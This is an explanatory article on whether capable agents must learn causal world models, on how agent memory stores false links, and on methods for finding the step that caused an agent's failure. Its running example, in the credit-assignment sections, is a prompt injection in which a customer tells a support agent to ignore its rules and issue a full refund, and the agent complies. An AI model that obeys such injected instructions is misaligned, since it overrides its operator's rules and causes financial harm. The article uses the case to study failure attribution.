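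The farmer in his windowless bedroom can illustrate the method. Put him in a simulated farmyard, at a random hour, and let him bet on whether there will be daylight within the hour. A correct bet pays 1 and a wrong one 0. A machine will force the rooster to crow with probability q, or make the sun rise with probability 1 − q. The farmer knows q but not which of the two happened. If s is the probability of sunrise after a forced crow, the probability of daylight is

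qs + (1 − q)

He should bet on daylight while this is above ½ and on darkness when it is below. An observer who sees him switch at a particular q can therefore calculate

s = 1 − 1/(2q)

A farmer who bets perfectly switches at q = 0.522, which gives an s of about 1/24. A farmer who believes crowing raises the sun takes s to be 1, so he never switches, and above 0.522 he loses more bets than he should. If the observer knows only that the farmer's regret is at most 0.02, the switch could come slightly early or late, and the estimate of s could be off by about 0.02.

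Richens and Everitt give the example of a doctor who moves to a ward where all the patients have had a treatment that cures some diseases and causes side effects. The doctor can't learn the new conditions by trying random decisions on patients. To keep making good decisions, he has to know how the treatment affects the diseases and how the diseases produce the symptoms. Richens and Everitt also prove that, conversely, an approximately correct causal model is enough to find low-regret decisions after any such change, even for a different reward.

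### What the theorem leaves open

The premises are strict. No one has tested a real agent on every possible change to every variable, and an agent that has faced fewer changes can still hold a false link. Richens and Everitt accept that such an agent would reveal only part of the causal graph. They add that training on many tasks gives an agent a reason to learn causes but may not make it able to. If the training data fit crow → sunrise and a common cause equally well, no agent can learn from the data which is right.

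The original theorem also does not cover the rooster, whose false link is about how its own action affects the world. *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation* (Ceriscioli and Mohan, 2025) extends the theorem to agents that change their surroundings, such as an industrial robot that moves around and transforms products.

A post on the Alignment Forum, *summary of robust agents learn causal world model*, objects that real agents have to discover a change through their senses, while the agent in the theorem is told about it. Richens and Everitt had argued that this makes their result stronger, because coping with an unknown change requires all the knowledge needed to cope with a known one. That is correct for agents that succeed at the harder task, but an agent that can't detect a change will often fail after it, and the theorem doesn't apply to agents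 that fail.

The same post objects to the term "world model". An observer can reconstruct a causal graph from the agent's choices, but that doesn't show that the agent contains or consults such a graph. Similarly, an observer can infer a consistent gambler's preferences from his bets without showing that he calculates anything. *Math for AI safety* (2026) interprets the theorem the same way. The theorem therefore limits which false links an agent acts on, not which ones it has stored.

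Later theorems replace the long list of changes with a long list of goals. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, consider an agent that can pursue goals with up to n steps and fails at most a fraction δ more often than the best possible agent. The observer offers it a choice between two incompatible goals. For a rooster, one goal might be that the hens come after at most k of its next 100 crows, and the other that they come after more than k. If the rooster switches goals when k is about 60, it must be treating its success rate as about 0.6. For an effect with true probability P, the error of such an estimate is at most

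√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

With P at 0.5 and δ at 0.1, the limit is 0.07 for goals of 101 steps and 0.02 for goals of 1,001 steps. For an effect that occurs 1% of the time, the limit at 101 steps is 0.015. This is larger than the effect's probability, so an agent can be this competent without having learned that the effect exists.

An agent that seeks only immediate results doesn't have to know any of these probabilities, only which action is most likely to work next. Richens and colleagues prove that its choices put no useful limit on what it believes about the world.

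These results assumed that the agent observes everything and never chooses at random. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) removes both assumptions, though random choices make the recovered model less accurate. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) also requires low regret only on average across a set of test goals. Its proof recovers the effects of interventions in fully observed worlds, provided the agent's choice of action counts as an intervention. It doesn't recover counterfactuals, such as whether the hens that came this morning would have come without the crow.

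Nayebi points out that no theorem of this kind can prove that an agent makes distinctions its goals never test. *World Models in Pieces* (2026) shows that if an agent is competent at only some goals, one can construct a different model of the world in which the same behaviour does equally well. The observer can then trust only the parts of the recovered model on which the agent's success depends. A rooster that the farmer never rewards for silence could pass all its tests while acting on a false link about crowing.

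### Wrong lessons in memory

Many language-model agents store notes on past runs and look up the relevant ones before they act. A false link in these notes outlasts the run that produced it. If the agent acts on the link in a later run, it stores notes on that run too, and they seem to support the link. *The Trap of Trajectory* (2026) examines how often this kind of memory misleads agents.

The paper distinguishes three sources of false links. One source is a common cause that appears in the record. In a simulated household, for example, the task of heating something brings up memories that mention a microwave and also makes "go to the microwave" the right action. The agent may then learn to go there whenever a memory mentions a microwave, whatever the task. Another source is a common cause that is missing from the record, such as a preference the user never stated.

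A false link can also arise from the choice of what to store, an error statisticians call collider bias. Suppose hens come on one morning in five and a fox, independently, on one morning in five, and a rooster's diary includes only mornings when at least one of them came. The hens came on every diary morning without a fox, but on only one in five of those with a fox. The diary therefore makes it look as if the fox keeps the hens away.

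The tests covered household tasks, science experiments, long conversations and online shopping, with four memory systems and three language models. These are the percentages for one of the models, Qwen3.6-27B, on the household tasks:

| Memory system | Accuracy on ordinary tasks | Misled, common cause recorded | Misled, common cause missing | Misled by selective storage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52 | 11 | 7 | 16 |
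| A-Mem | 76 | 40 | 62 | 33 |
| Mem0 | 64 | 45 | 68 | 38 |
| G-Memory | 69 | 48 | 74 | 42 |
| AriGraph | 86 | 53 | 77 | 46 |

The system with the highest accuracy was also the most easily misled. Retrieving fewer memories wouldn't fix this, because each system retrieves useful and misleading memories by the same kind of matching. After one misleading retrieval, later decisions also got worse, though they sometimes partly recovered.

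Part of the increase comes from the test's design, because it includes questions chosen to trigger false links in memory, and an agent without a memory has no such links to follow. The labels are also somewhat uncertain. The benchmark attributes a correlation to a missing common cause when the record contains no causal path between the two events. A coincidence could also lack such a path, although further statistical tests check each case.

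The paper's remedy, CAMEL, works on the numerical form in which a memory system stores each entry. At storage, it removes what comes from the shared context. At retrieval, it demotes entries whose relevance depends on features it treats as non-causal. The paper reports that this reduced all three kinds of false link and usually kept or improved accuracy. But neither step makes the agent try a different action, so CAMEL can weaken a link without producing the evidence needed to tell whether it is false.

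### Finding the step that caused a failure

When an agent fails, its developer also has to assign credit, and a false link can lead the developer to fix the wrong step. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) gives an example in which a customer's message tells a support agent to ignore its rules and issue a full refund. The agent finds the order, chooses to obey the message, issues the refund and confirms it to the customer. The choice to obey is the step to blame, since the refund only carried it out.

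Shah's program, CAR, tests each step by keeping everything before it unchanged, having the language model choose the step again, and letting the run continue. After many repetitions, it compares the share of bad outcomes with the original failure. CAR can also force a particular action, change what a tool returned, edit the earlier conversation or switch to another model.

A fresh choice at one step also leads to fresh choices at all the later ones, which can make an idle step look important. Suppose the support agent gives in to the message in 30% of runs and everything else is routine:

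| Step chosen again | Bad outcomes in the re-runs | Apparent effect |
|---|---|---|
| Looks up the order | 30% | 70 points |
| Decides to refund | 30% | 70 points |
| Issues the refund | 100% | 0 |
| Writes the confirmation | 100% | 0 |

Looking up the order seems to matter as much as the decision only because the agent decides again afterwards. Shah therefore blames the latest step whose effect is statistically distinguishable from zero, which here is the decision.

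He tested CAR on artificial cases with known causes. In a run of three steps, it correctly identified the middle one as the cause. In another test, the outcome was bad only if two steps both went wrong. Each step apparently went wrong 30% of the time when rechosen, so rechoosing both would reduce the chance of a bad outcome from 1 to 0.09, a total effect of 0.91. Testing one step at a time counts part of that effect twice. CAR's version of the Shapley value gave the two steps 0.44 and 0.45, close to the correct 0.455 each, and gave an irrelevant third step almost nothing.

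These tests show that the calculation works on small artificial problems. CAR also needs tools that it can safely run again, and Shah's demonstrations used imitation tools. Rerunning a real refund tool to find out why an agent issued a refund would issue more refunds.

The usual alternative is to have a language model read the record and identify the step that caused the failure. Shah cites a best accuracy of about 14% for this on Who&When, a benchmark of failed runs by teams of language models. He gives no score for CAR on the same benchmark, so we don't yet know how much re-running would improve on that accuracy.

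Judges have done better since. Wang and colleagues tested DCFA, their method of reasoning about imagined corrections, on the benchmark's 184 records. Of these, 126 come from automatically generated teams and average 9 steps, and 58 come from hand-built teams and average 52. The figures are the percentages of records in which the judge named the right step:

| Judge | Short records: one prompt | Best earlier method | DCFA | Long records: one prompt | Best earlier method | DCFA |
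|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-671B | 17 | 40 | 53 | 3 | 21 | 22 |
| GPT-5 | 16 | 32 | 48 | 3 | 16 | 24 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 27 | 34 | 46 | 5 | 16 | 19 |

Most of the improvement came from the method rather than the model, since GPT-5 with a single prompt did about as well as the older judges. Even with DCFA, the judges missed about half of the steps at fault in short records and more than three quarters in long ones. All three models date from 2025, so the table doesn't show how well the strongest models of late 2026 would do.

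In DCFA, a hypothetical correction leaves the later steps of the run unchanged, though in a real run they would respond to the correction, as they do in CAR. Removing these hypothetical corrections lowers DCFA's average accuracy only from 32.7% to 30.1% and cuts its running time from about 300 seconds to 32.

Who&When marks the earliest step whose correction would have saved the run, whereas CAR looks for the latest step at which another try could still save it. Suppose the support agent makes a final check that catches one bad refund in ten. Who&When would still mark the decision to refund. With 20 re-runs, CAR would usually miss the check's small effect and mark the same decision. With 200, it would detect that effect and mark the check instead. A developer might reasonably repair either step, but improving the check would leave the agent just as likely to obey the next customer who tells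 it to ignore its rules.
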